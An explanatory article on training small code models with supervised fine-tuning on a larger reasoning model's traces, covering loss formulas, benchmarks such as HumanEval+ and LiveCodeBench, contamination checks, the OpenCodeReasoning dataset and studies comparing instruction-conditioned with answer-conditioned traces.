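# Training small code models on a larger model's reasoning traces, and whether the traces help

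## Reasoning models, code benchmarks and learning from a larger model

A language model is a program that continues text. It computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. It writes code the same way, continuing a person's description of a task with a function that performs it. Developers have found that large models solve more hard problems when they write out their working, often several pages of it, before the answer. A model trained to do this is called a reasoning model, and the working is called its reasoning trace.

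Large reasoning models are expensive to run, so developers who want something cheaper often take a smaller model and further train it on reasoning traces that a large one has written. This practice spread quickly after early 2025, but how much the traces themselves improve the smaller model's programming is not fully settled.

### What a reasoning model writes

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning model R1, includes a short sample output. The task is to write a Python class that stores words with their definitions and looks them up. The output opens with a marker for the start of the reasoning, followed by a few hundred words of loose first-person prose. The reasoning covers using a built-in Python dictionary to hold the entries, returning a fixed message when a word is missing, and treating "Apple" and "apple" as different words. It then goes through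 the example in the task and confirms the result. The final answer follows a closing marker and is tidier, with a brief explanation around a ten-line class.

The trace can help because each token depends on the ones before it, so the model can try ideas and drop them before it starts the program. A model that must start the program at once can't do this. On 366 problems from mathematics competitions held in 2024, R1 solved 61.8% and wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem, while OpenAI's GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, solved 24.7% with an average of 711 tokens. Taking a majority vote over 16 of GPT-4o's answers barely raised its score. The two models differ in many other ways, so the gap does not measure the effect of the trace alone.

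Programmers also use "trace" to mean an execution trace, a log of which lines of a program ran, in what order, and what value each variable held. The computer produces this log by running the code, so it is accurate. A reasoning trace can contain false statements, including false statements about what a program will do. The two are most alike in one of the four tasks in *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024), where a model reads a program and an input and has to predict the output without running anything. Whatever the model writes before its prediction is still a reasoning trace, even if it goes through the program line by line.

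### Teacher and student

A small model usually learns from a larger model's traces through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which means training an existing model further on given target texts. At each position in a target text, the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to raise the probability it gives to the token that actually comes next. The large model that writes the target texts is the teacher, and the smaller model that trains on them is the student.

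For a set of $N$ problems, *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) gives the quantity to minimise as

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(r_i, y_i \mid x_i)$$

where $x_i$ is the problem, $r_i$ the teacher's trace, $y_i$ the final answer and $\theta$ the student's parameters. The logarithm splits into two parts, $\log p_\theta(r_i \mid x_i) + \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i, r_i)$. Training on the first part makes the student more likely to write the teacher's trace, and training on the second makes it more likely to write the teacher's program once the trace is there. Answer-only training keeps the same problems and programs but removes the trace, which leaves $\log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$.

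Traces are usually much longer than programs, so under this formula most of what the student practises is the teacher's prose. Some developers correct for this. *Feyospace-v1* (2026), a recipe for cybersecurity models, counts each reasoning token at 0.8 of an answer token and scales each example's loss so that a long trace does not dominate merely because of its length. The loss also does not depend on whether the program works, so the student learns from faulty programs as readily as from sound ones unless somebody removes the faulty ones beforehand.

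### Scoring a program by running it

Functional verification means checking a program by running it against tests or a trusted reference design. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) argued for scoring code models this way in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. Many different programs can do the same job, so similarity to a reference solution is a poor guide to correctness. In their samples, wrong programs often scored higher than right ones on BLEU, a standard measure of textual overlap. They therefore wrote HumanEval, a set of 164 small Python problems, and ran each generated program against unit tests, which pair an input with the expected output.

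Their metric was pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled programs passes every test. To estimate it for one problem, the evaluator draws $n$ programs, counts the $c$ that pass, and computes

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

before averaging over all problems. With $k = 1$ this reduces to $c/n$. So pass@1 is the share of problems that a single sampled program solves, and it is the figure most papers on students report.

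A benchmark can count incorrect code as correct if its tests miss the error. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of HumanEval problem 58, which asks for the sorted list of elements that two lists share. ChatGPT's function built the sorted list correctly but then converted it to a set, a Python type that does not keep order. It passed all the original tests, but it fails when both lists are [6, 8, 1], because it returns the numbers in a different order from the correct answer, [1, 6, 8]. Liu and colleagues generated many more inputs and compared each program's output with that of a reference solution, raising the average number of tests per problem from 9.6 to 764. On the enlarged benchmark, HumanEval+, pass rates for 26 models fell by as much as 19.3% to 28.9%, depending on $k$, and two open models that had ranked below ChatGPT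 moved above it.

MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems) also has an extended version, MBPP+. *daVinci-LLM* (2026) describes the original as 974 short Python tasks for entry-level programmers, with three tests each, and *DolphCoder* (2024) reports that MBPP+ has 35 times as many tests. *PaT* (2026) points out that the original has another flaw, because its prompts contain the tests used for scoring.

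Contest problems are harder, and they better show what a reasoning trace might be for. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) includes one called "Backspace", from the contest website Codeforces. The program receives two strings, *s* and *t*, and must decide whether someone typing *s* one character at a time can end up with *t* if they may press Backspace instead of typing any character. Backspace deletes the last remaining letter, if there is one. For example, "ababa" can produce "ba", by pressing Backspace instead of the first and fourth letters, but not "bb".

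The wording gives little indication that the solution is to compare the strings from the end. If the last letters match, the program moves one step left in both strings. If they differ, it skips two letters of *s*, because a Backspace replaces one letter and deletes another. The strings can have up to 100,000 characters and the program has two seconds to run, so trying every combination of key presses would take too long. Contestants see a few example tests, but hidden tests determine whether a solution is accepted.

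"Backspace" comes from the same kind of source as CodeContests, the dataset that Li and colleagues assembled from Codeforces and earlier collections. All the training problems in CodeContests are older than its test problems. Li and colleagues also added generated tests, because 30% to 60% of the programs that passed the tests in existing datasets were wrong. In CodeContests, 4% of passing programs are wrong.

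Jain and colleagues built LiveCodeBench from LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces problems, 511 of them by May 2024. They recorded the date of each contest so that an evaluator can test a model only on problems newer than its training data. GPT-4o did considerably worse on LeetCode problems published from November 2023 onward, right after its training data ended, which suggests that its training data included many of the older ones.

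Jain and colleagues also found that some models, mostly fine-tuned open ones, did well on HumanEval but badly on LiveCodeBench. Students are fine-tuned open models too, so a good HumanEval+ or MBPP+ score is weak evidence that a student has learned to solve unfamiliar problems. A score on recent contest problems is better evidence.

### From short rationales to R1

Researchers trained small models on a large model's explanations before reasoning models existed. Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, prompted Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM to give a short rationale with each answer. For a question about how much more carpet a room needs, the rationale was that area is length times width, followed by the multiplication. They then trained student models, versions of T5 with 220 million to 11 billion parameters, to predict the answer and produce the rationale at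 once. The combined loss was $\mathcal{L}_{\text{label}} + \lambda \mathcal{L}_{\text{rationale}}$, where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the rationale loss.

The rationales helped. On one language-inference dataset, a student trained with rationales on an eighth of the examples beat a student trained on all the examples without rationales. But the tasks were language inference, commonsense questions and arithmetic word problems, not code. The rationales served as extra instruction during training, and the trained student answered without writing one first. Also in 2023, Microsoft researchers trained Orca, a model with 13 billion parameters, on longer explanations from GPT-4.

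R1, which DeepSeek released in January 2025, changed the scale and purpose of learning from a larger model. DeepSeek produced its long traces mainly by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a problem many times and training favours the attempts that end in a correct answer. Unlike OpenAI's earlier reasoning model o1, R1 showed its traces in full, so anyone could collect them. DeepSeek put together about 800,000 training examples. Roughly 600,000 were reasoning examples. An intermediate version of R1 answered each of these problems several times, and DeepSeek kept only the correct answers. The rest covered writing, factual questions and other everyday requests. Code accounted for 211,129 examples, averaging 7,436 tokens each.

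With this set DeepSeek fine-tuned six open models from the Qwen and Llama families, using SFT alone. These students write a trace every time they answer. *DeepSeek-R1* reports their scores on LiveCodeBench problems from August 2024 to January 2025:

| Model | Parameters (billions) | LiveCodeBench pass@1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen | 1.5 | 16.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen | 7 | 37.6 |
| R1-Distill-Llama | 8 | 39.6 |
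| R1-Distill-Qwen | 14 | 53.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen | 32 | 57.2 |
| R1-Distill-Llama | 70 | 57.5 |
| GPT-4o (no trace) | not public | 32.9 |
| R1 | 671 | 65.9 |

The smallest student easily beat GPT-4o on competition mathematics but reached only half its score on code. The student started from a model specialised in mathematics, and nearly half of its training examples were mathematical, which makes the gap less surprising. DeepSeek also applied reinforcement learning directly to the Qwen model it had used for its 32-billion-parameter student. That version scored 40.2% on code, 17 points below the student.

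These scores are from early 2025 and are now useful mainly for comparing training recipes. They are a poor guide to what the best code models can do today, because code models have improved a great deal since then. By late 2025, scores on HumanEval already had little room left to rise. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) reported top results above 95%, up from single digits a few years earlier.

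### Why the question is open

DeepSeek compared its students with other companies' models and with a model trained with reinforcement learning, but not with a student trained on the same problems and programs without the traces. The students in the table received a large set of problems, answers that DeepSeek had checked, and traces, and the scores cannot show which of the three helped. Details of the training recipe also matter a good deal. In *OpenCodeReasoning*, Ahmad, Narenthiran and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter student that beat DeepSeek's student of the same size by more than 13 points, although R1 was the teacher of both.

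Training on traces takes much more computation than training on answers alone, which is one reason to ask whether the traces help. The "Backspace" solution that Li and colleagues print has 26 lines, or perhaps two or three hundred tokens, while DeepSeek's average code example had more than seven thousand. The teacher has to generate all of those tokens, and the student has to train on them and then write something of similar length for each new problem. *Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation* (2026) warns that students can learn to write needlessly long traces along with gaining the teacher's ability. If training on answers alone worked nearly as well, most of this computation would be unnecessary.

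The other reason is that a student might copy the manner of a trace without the skill behind it. When R1-Zero, R1's predecessor, was trained with reinforcement learning that favoured correct answers, its count of words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" rose five- to sevenfold. SFT instead makes a student more likely to write "wait" because the word comes next in the trace, whether or not the student then finds a mistake. Some of the manner also came from human editing rather than problem-solving, since DeepSeek had people rewrite early traces in a conversational first-person style that users liked. DeepSeek cautions against reading that style as a sign of human-like intelligence.

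Some evidence supports this worry. *Feyospace-v1* reports that small students learned reliably from detailed traces, but when a trace skipped intermediate steps that a small student could not reconstruct, the student imitated the short form "without acquiring the underlying computation". That diagnosis rests on a study of individual cases and concerns terse traces, so it leaves open whether long traces teach skill or only give the student more to imitate. Answering that would require training two students from the same starting model on the same problems and programs, one with the traces and one without, and testing both on problems unlike any in the training set.

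## How a trace becomes a training example

A student trained on traces and an answer-only student can start from the same problems and teacher responses, differing only in how much of each response goes into the target text. Most of the work is in assembling those problems and responses. OpenCodeReasoning, a dataset that NVIDIA released in April 2025, is a useful example because Ahmad and colleagues describe its construction in detail. It contains 736,712 Python responses to 28,904 contest problems, all written by R1. *OpenThoughts* (2025) reports that users can also see the traces of Google's Gemini and Alibaba's QwQ, so R1 was not the only possible teacher.

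### Collecting the problems

Ahmad and colleagues pooled four public collections: TACO, APPS, CodeContests and a set of Codeforces problems that the OpenR1 project had gathered. The problems come from ten websites. Codeforces supplies 10,403 of them, a little over a third, and more than half of the responses, while LeetCode supplies 777 problems.

Public collections often contain the same problems, so Ahmad and colleagues next removed duplicates by exact matching, which drops a problem only if its text is identical to another's. A copy with one sentence reworded stays in, so the student trains on that problem twice as often as on others.

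*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), which describes a later NVIDIA model, used stricter methods. It pooled OpenCodeReasoning's problems with two other collections and compared the sample inputs and outputs printed in each statement, because two problems with the same samples are very probably the same problem, even if they are worded differently. It also compared statements by their n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words. Together, the two methods removed about 24.2% of the prompts. Much of that repetition may come from overlap between the three collections, so the figure does not show how many duplicates exact matching missed in OpenCodeReasoning itself.

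### Checking for overlap with the benchmarks

If a benchmark problem is also in the training set, the student may have memorised its solution. Developers call this contamination, and they call looking for it decontamination. Contamination matters especially when testing whether traces help. A student can repeat a memorised program without reasoning, so leaked problems would tend to hide any advantage the traces gave.

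OpenCodeReasoning's problems come from the same websites as LiveCodeBench's, so overlap was a real possibility. Ahmad and colleagues checked for it in three stages, against LiveCodeBench, CodeContests, HumanEval and MBPP:

1. They converted every problem to an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and found the nearest benchmark problem by cosine similarity. This measure is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated. The threshold was 0.7.
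2. Two language models, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, judged whether the paired problems meant the same thing.
3. The researchers read the 90 suspicious cases that remained, about 0.3% of the dataset. They found no paraphrases and kept all 28,904 problems.

The first stage is the weak point, because a pair that scores below the threshold never reaches the judges or the human readers. Contest problems are usually told as stories, and very different stories can require the same algorithm. A made-up problem about a conveyor belt that drops parcels could need the same backward comparison as "Backspace" but share almost no words with it.

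*TRACER* (2026) gives some idea of how common such pairs are. It used embeddings to find similar-looking pairs between three older code training sets and HumanEval, MBPP and LiveCodeBench, then labelled a sample by hand. Of 540 pairs, 29 were functionally identical, 108 were nearly identical, 128 shared only their logic and 275 were unrelated. These proportions apply only to pairs that already looked alike, and OpenCodeReasoning was not one of the three training sets. Whether shared logic should count as contamination is a matter of judgement, since the training is meant to teach a model to apply an algorithm learned on one problem to another.

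*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), the predecessor of Nemotron-Cascade 2, used a simpler rule and removed any example that shared a 9-gram with a benchmark problem. The rule catches copied sentences but not paraphrases. It can also discard unrelated problems, because contest statements often share stock phrases of nine or more words, such as "the first line of the input contains a single integer".

The safest check for contamination is to test on problems that did not exist during training. Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) describe NVIDIA's successor to the OpenCodeReasoning pipeline in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*. They removed all problems in their three main benchmarks, including those of the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), and duplicates of those problems from the training data. They then ran a version of their larger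 model during the 2026 olympiad, before its problems were public. It scored 535.4 points out of 600, above the best human contestant's 498.27. Contamination can't explain that score. However, the live run used up to 50 submissions per problem and as many as 760 processors, so the score measures the whole system and is weak evidence of what the student learned from traces.

### Sampling and cleaning the responses

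Once the problems were chosen, R1 answered each of them many times. Ahmad and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6, which makes likely tokens likelier. A token that was twice as probable as another becomes about 3.2 times as probable. They also set top-p to 0.95, so R1 drew each token from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 95%. These settings leave enough randomness that the same problem yields different traces and often different programs.

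They began every response with the marker that opens the reasoning, so that R1 could not go straight to the program, and they cut each response off at 16,000 tokens. A response that reached the limit in the middle of its reasoning would have no program, so the limit probably excluded some of the hardest problems from the dataset, or at least their longest traces.

Ahmad and colleagues cleaned the responses mostly by checking their format. They checked that each response had a trace between the opening and closing markers, separated the trace from the rest, and checked that the rest contained a marked block of code. They dropped the few responses that had code blocks inside the trace, because those complicate scoring. Finally, they parsed each program with the tool Tree Sitter to check that it followed the grammar of its language. This left an average of about 25 responses per problem, from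 37 for Codeforces to fewer than 11 for the contest site Kattis.

Checking that a program parses is a much weaker test than checking that it works. A program for "Backspace" that compares the strings from the wrong end parses but gives wrong answers. Ahmad and colleagues also tried running the programs against tests, but the finished dataset includes programs that would fail them.

Other teams choose a different balance between the number of problems and the number of traces per problem. For the first stage of Nemotron-Cascade, R1 wrote an average of 8.3 responses to each of 172,000 problems. Ficek and colleagues had only 22,000 problems but collected 1.2 million traces for their smaller student, roughly 55 per problem, with more for the difficult ones. In some of their examples, the teacher improves an earlier solution, and the student's input includes that solution as well as the problem.

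### The training objective

Each cleaned response becomes one long sequence of tokens $s_1, \dots, s_T$, made up of the problem $x$, the trace $r$ and the program $y$, with markers between them. The loss for the example is

$$\ell(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t \log p_\theta(s_t \mid s_1, \dots, s_{t-1})$$

where $m_t$ is 0 for tokens of the problem and 1 for tokens of the trace and the program. Practitioners say that the problem is masked. The student still reads it, since every later prediction depends on it, but training does not push the student to write problems. When people use the student, they supply the problem themselves.

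Minimising this loss is the same as maximising $\log p_\theta(r, y \mid x)$. Token by token, its two parts, one for the trace and one for the program, are

$$\log p_\theta(r, y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{|r|} \log p_\theta(r_t \mid x, r_{<t}) + \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, r, y_{<t})$$

Here $|r|$ and $|y|$ are the numbers of tokens in the trace and the program, and $r_{<t}$ is the part of the trace before token $t$. The split follows from the chain rule of probability, so it is exact for any trace, good or bad. Some papers, such as *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning* (2025), use $y$ for the trace and the answer together.

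In the second sum, the student always predicts the program after reading the teacher's trace. Once trained, it has to write a program after its own trace, which may be worse than the teacher's. If that trace settles on a wrong method, a student that has learned the second part well will follow it and write an incorrect program.

Answer-only training leaves only $\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$. This looks like the second sum above, but the code is harder to predict because the student can't read the trace. In the trace for "Backspace", the decision to compare the strings from the end might come after two thousand tokens of failed ideas. A student trained on the trace can read that decision before it starts the program, so writing the code is close to transcription. The answer-only student has to make the decision in the first few lines of code, when it sets a variable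 to the last position in the string instead of the first.

A student that reasons first can also reach a program by many routes. Its overall chance of writing $y$ is

$$\sum_{r} p_\theta(r \mid x)\, p_\theta(y \mid x, r)$$

added up over every trace that it might write. One training example directly raises one term of this sum, the one for the teacher's trace. That is a reason to sample R1 25 times per problem: the student sees several routes to a solution, although some of them lead to wrong programs.

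### Three target formats

A training example can contain the full trace, a shortened trace or no trace. Griot, Scotti and Abraham (2026) used the same template for all three in *Compress-Distill*. The user's question comes first, and the student is trained to produce a reasoning block followed by the answer. Only the contents of the block change. Their questions covered mathematics, science, medicine and everyday knowledge rather than programming, but the method would work the same way for code.

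Griot and colleagues began with about 283,000 traces from each of two teachers, all ending in a correct answer. They gave another model the question, the trace and the answer, and asked for a shorter trace that kept the essential steps and insights. Two such models cut the traces to between 8.6% and 21% of their original length in characters. As a cruder alternative, they cut off the original trace at the length of the rewritten one. A truncated trace can stop before the teacher has found the solution, in which case the target jumps from an unfinished argument to a correct answer.

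Researchers do not all mean the same thing by the answer-only format. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) made their version by deleting the reasoning block from 20,480 mathematics responses. The remaining text included a step-by-step summary as well as the final answer, because the teacher wrote a summary after it finished reasoning. The students trained without traces therefore still saw a short worked solution. R1 also often includes a brief explanation with its code. Researchers who keep that explanation are running a different experiment from those who keep only the code, even if both call it answer-only training.

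Removing the traces takes less away from a coding student than from one that answers multiple-choice questions. Most of the questions that Griot and colleagues used have a single letter as their answer, so without the trace the student sees almost nothing of how to solve them. A 200-token program, however, contains the whole method in executable form. Results from multiple-choice questions may therefore overstate how much a coding student loses without traces.

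### Where the loss falls

Suppose R1 writes a 6,000-token trace and a 200-token program, which is close to the average length of DeepSeek's own code examples. The problem is masked, so it adds nothing to the loss. The trace contributes 6,000 of the remaining 6,200 terms, or about 97%. The program, the only part that a test can check, contributes the other 3%.

Newer teachers write much longer responses. On the IOI 2025 problems, Ficek and colleagues measured an average of 120,456 tokens per response for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the teacher of their main models, and 85,927 for another teacher, GLM-5.2. Even a 1,500-token final program would make up less than 2% of either.

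Feyospace-v1's developers are not alone in adjusting the loss for length. BashCoder-R1 is a model that writes scripts in Bash, the command language of Linux systems. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BashCoder-R1*, trained it on 12,334 examples, whose traces a teacher wrote after seeing the finished script. Their loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{(x, z)} \frac{1}{|z|} \sum_{t=1}^{|z|} \log p_\theta(z_t \mid x, z_{<t})$$

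where $z$ is the trace and script together. Dividing by the length $|z|$ keeps long traces from dominating training, as Yu and colleagues intended, but it does so only between examples. Take one example with a 6,000-token trace and another with a 1,000-token trace, each with a 200-token program:

| | Long example's share of the total weight | Short example's share of the total weight | Program's share within the long example | Program's share within the short example |
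|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 84% | 16% | 3% | 17% |
| Divided by length | 50% | 50% | 3% | 17% |

The short example counts for more after the change, but the balance between trace and program inside each example stays the same. Lowering the weight of trace tokens alters that balance, though a small reduction has little effect. Feyospace-v1's weight of 0.8 would reduce the trace's share in the long example from 97% to 96%. For the program to make up half of the total, each trace token would need one-thirtieth the weight of a program token.

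However, a token affects training only to the extent that the student predicts it poorly, and a student that already writes fluent English will predict many trace tokens well from the start. A 97% share of the loss therefore doesn't mean that 97% of what the student learns is prose style. The most informative tokens may be the few where the trace changes direction, such as the one where it turns to the end of the string. The loss gives these tokens the same weight as the filler around them.

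The loss is a poor guide to which format works best, because a low loss can simply mean that the target text was easy to predict. When Griot and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter student, the answer-only version finished with a lower average loss than the full-trace version (0.289 against 0.314) but had much lower accuracy. Truncated traces also gave a lower loss than rewritten ones of the same length, and usually lower accuracy.

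### OpenCodeReasoning's students and their rivals

Ahmad and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models of three sizes on the full traces, passing through the dataset three times. They compared the results with DeepSeek's students on 279 LiveCodeBench problems dated August 2024 to February 2025 and on CodeContests:

| Model | LiveCodeBench, all problems (pass@1, %) | LiveCodeBench, hard problems (pass@1, %) | CodeContests (pass@1, %) |
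|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's student, 7B | 38.0 | 7.0 | 11.1 |
| OpenCodeReasoning student, 7B | 51.3 | 18.0 | 18.1 |
| DeepSeek's student, 14B | 51.3 | 17.1 | 17.6 |
| OpenCodeReasoning student, 14B | 59.4 | 27.6 | 23.6 |
| DeepSeek's student, 32B | 58.1 | 28.5 | 18.3 |
| OpenCodeReasoning student, 32B | 61.8 | 31.5 | 24.6 |
| R1, the teacher | 65.6 | 37.4 | 26.2 |

The student with 32 billion parameters (32B) came within 4 points of a teacher about twenty times its size. Ahmad and colleagues averaged their own students' LiveCodeBench scores over 64 runs but ran the other models once. On 279 problems, a single run's score can vary by about three points in either direction by chance. The 13.3-point lead at 7B is far too large to be due to chance, but the 3.7-point lead at 32B is less certain.

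DeepSeek's students also learned from R1's traces, so the gap must come from something else. DeepSeek's 7B student started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, while the strongest 7B student in the table started from the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The starting model matters even when the data stay the same. For example, with OpenCodeReasoning, the instruction-tuned version of the 7B model scored 2.8 points more than the base version. The training data also differed. DeepSeek's set covered many subjects, whereas OpenCodeReasoning is all code and has about three and a half times as many code examples. Either difference could account for much of the gap, and we can't separate their effects using the table.

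Ahmad and colleagues' comparison, like DeepSeek's, includes no student trained only on answers. The other distilled models in it, such as OpenThinker and OlympicCoder, also learned from reasoning traces.

Comparing a model before and after training avoids the problem of different starting points, but it still doesn't isolate the effect of the traces. The smaller student trained by Ficek and colleagues went from 17.6% to 70.7% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a harder benchmark related to LiveCodeBench, after SFT on their 1.2 million examples. The student was already a reasoning model, and the training gave it new problems, programs and traces all at once.

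## Traces written with the answer in view

In OpenCodeReasoning (Ahmad et al.), R1 wrote every trace from the problem statement alone, so each trace records its search for a solution. Such traces are instruction-conditioned. A developer can also show the teacher a correct program along with the problem and ask for reasoning that leads to it, which produces an answer-conditioned trace. The BashCoder-R1 paper did this with finished scripts. The developer then removes the program from the prompt, so the student's training example has the same form either way. The student trains as if the teacher had found the solution unaided.

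### Rescuing problems that the teacher cannot solve

A teacher that sees only the problem can supply correct traces only for problems it can solve, so the hardest problems drop out of the training set. Li and Mooney (2024), in *Distilling Algorithmic Reasoning from LLMs via Explaining Solution Programs*, drew 200 random problems from the CodeContests training set and found that only 12% of GPT-4's programs were correct. Newer teachers have the same problem with harder tasks. Su, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *ACC*, asked DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking to resolve issues in software projects, and only about 10% of its attempts succeeded. When they then showed it the verified patch (the code change that resolves the issue) and asked for reasoning to match, they could keep every trace.

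The method goes back to the self-taught reasoner, or STaR. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, write short rationales for a set of questions. They fine-tuned it on the rationales that led to correct answers and repeated the process with the improved model, so GPT-J was both teacher and student. The loop eventually stalled because questions the model kept failing gave it nothing to train on. They therefore added a step called rationalisation, in which they marked the correct answer to each failed question in the prompt and asked for a rationale again. Sampling at a higher temperature was a poor substitute because GPT-J then reached more correct answers through wrong reasoning, and training on that reasoning made later versions worse.

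Rationalisation helped on some tasks. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life, GPT-J scored 60.0% after training on answers alone, 68.8% with the basic loop and 72.5% with rationalisation added. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, rationalisation raised the score only from 10.1% to 10.7%. It had supplied rationales for just 0.5% of the GSM8K training problems, which suggests that GPT-J could seldom write a calculation that reached the answer even when shown the answer. *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (2023) makes the related criticism that STaR gives difficult examples too little weight when rationalisation fails.

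A stronger model that is shown the answer can copy it instead of solving the problem. In *OpenMathInstruct-1*, Toshniwal, Moshkov and colleagues (2024) showed the open model Mixtral a written reference solution for each mathematics problem, to get solutions that mixed prose with Python. Mixtral then answered considerably more problems correctly, but many of its solutions did little more than print the answer from the reference. These were difficult to filter out because the copying took so many forms. Toshniwal and colleagues instead replaced the computed numbers in the reference with letters, so that "7 + 2 = 9" became "7 + 2 = M" and Mixtral had to do the arithmetic itself. On the MATH dataset of competition problems, Mixtral produced at least one correct solution for 85.9% of the training problems with these altered references, compared with 80.1% without any reference.

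### Explaining programs that already exist

The known answer to a contest problem is a program, and contest websites hold many accepted ones. *Explaining Competitive-Level Programming Solutions using LLMs* (2023) reports that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could describe such programs faithfully and clearly. Li and Mooney used this ability to create training data by giving GPT-4 the shortest Python solution to each CodeContests problem and asking for an editorial, the kind of walk-through that contest organisers publish. Each editorial had six parts, including how one might arrive at the idea, a step-by-step explanation and common pitfalls.

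The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the 8,248 editorials left after cleaning, so that it could write an editorial from the problem alone. They then gave that editorial as a hint to a copy of GPT-3.5 that had not been fine-tuned, which wrote the program. They tested this on 246 Codeforces problems newer than GPT-3.5's training data, with ten attempts at each. GPT-3.5 solved 3.3% of the problems (8) without hints, 4.9% with the full editorial as a hint, and 6.1% (15) with only the step-by-step part. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on the same problems and programs, without editorials, lowered the rate to 1.6%.

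The hints seem to have taught something about efficiency. Of the programs that passed the public example tests, the judge rejected 42% to 57% of those from the baselines for running too slowly, while half of those written from step-by-step hints were fully correct. But the gains come from a handful of problems, and Li and Mooney singled out the step-by-step part because it scored best on the test itself. They also couldn't compare against a student trained on instruction-conditioned traces, because GPT-4 solved too few problems to supply them.

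### Changing only the prompt

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, ran that comparison on reasoning models. They gave Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, the same mathematics problems under two prompts. One prompt showed only the problem, and the other added the correct answer and asked for a reasoning trace that arrives at it. Qwen3-8B wrote two traces per problem under each prompt, and Lee and colleagues kept the first one that ended in the correct answer. That left 935 problems with a correct trace under both prompts. They then fine-tuned two copies of Qwen3-8B by the same recipe, one on each set of 935 traces.

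| Test | Student trained on instruction-conditioned traces (%) | Student trained on answer-conditioned traces (%) | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 95.4 | 90.5 | 4.9 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 95.1 | 78.9 | 16.2 |
| Minerva (university-level science and mathematics) | 48.7 | 38.5 | 10.2 |
| AIME 2024–2025 (olympiad-level mathematics) | 71.7 | 44.4 | 27.2 |
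| MBPP+ (code) | 68.3 | 58.8 | 9.5 |
| HumanEval+ (code) | 72.8 | 63.6 | 9.2 |

All the figures are averages over three training runs, and the two code rows come from a separate pair of training sets. Qwen3-8B scored 95.2% on MATH-500 before fine-tuning. Training on its own instruction-conditioned traces left that score about the same, while training on its own answer-conditioned traces lowered it a lot. The gap between the two kinds of traces was zero on the easiest of MATH-500's five difficulty levels and around 20 points on the hardest two. There was no measurable gap on two multiple-choice benchmarks.

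Lee and colleagues then kept the answer in the prompt and varied only the instruction:

| Instruction, with the answer visible | Points lost on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| Write reasoning that arrives at the answer | 16.2 |
| Derive the answer from scratch and reveal it only at the end | 4.3 |
| "Final-check" (neutral wording) | 1.3 |
| "Out-of-band" (neutral wording) | 0.7 |

Most of the damage came from the request to reason towards the answer, and seeing the answer did little harm by itself. The two smallest figures are slightly uncertain because Lee and colleagues trained those students with a memory-saving variant of the recipe. One instruction-conditioned student trained the same way scored 96.2%, and against that score the losses would be 2.5 and 1.9 points.

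Trace length does not explain the gap. The answer-conditioned traces were about 5,800 characters shorter on average, so Lee and colleagues cut each instruction-conditioned trace to the length of its answer-conditioned counterpart, keeping the correct answer at the end. Another student trained on these shortened traces scored 95.0%.

The answer did appear early more often in the answer-conditioned traces, coming within the first fifth of 47.4% of them and 26.6% of the instruction-conditioned ones. A student trained only on the 438 answer-conditioned traces with an early answer scored 64.2% on MATH-500, while one trained on the other 497 scored 86.2%. In each of the 438 traces, Lee and colleagues then deleted only the line where the answer first appeared. This removed about 1.4% of the text, and the student's score rose to 88.8%.

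Training on answer-conditioned traces also lowered the completion rate. With a limit of 32,768 tokens, the student trained on them gave no usable answer to 7.4% of the MATH-500 problems, compared with 0.4% for the other student. Its own traces were about 29% longer than the other student's, even though it had trained on shorter ones. Unfinished answers explain only part of its lower accuracy, because it still scored 9.5 points lower on the problems that both students finished.

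### The same experiment on code

For code, Lee and colleagues used the 474 problems in MBPP's training set, with the reference program in place of the final answer. Qwen3-8B again wrote traces with and without seeing it. They kept a trace only if its program passed all of the problem's tests. This left 379 problems with a passing program under both prompts. The student trained on answer-conditioned traces still solved 9.5 percentage points fewer of the MBPP+ problems and 9.2 fewer of the HumanEval+ problems than the student trained on the other traces. Filtering by tests can't catch this damage because the tests check only the program.

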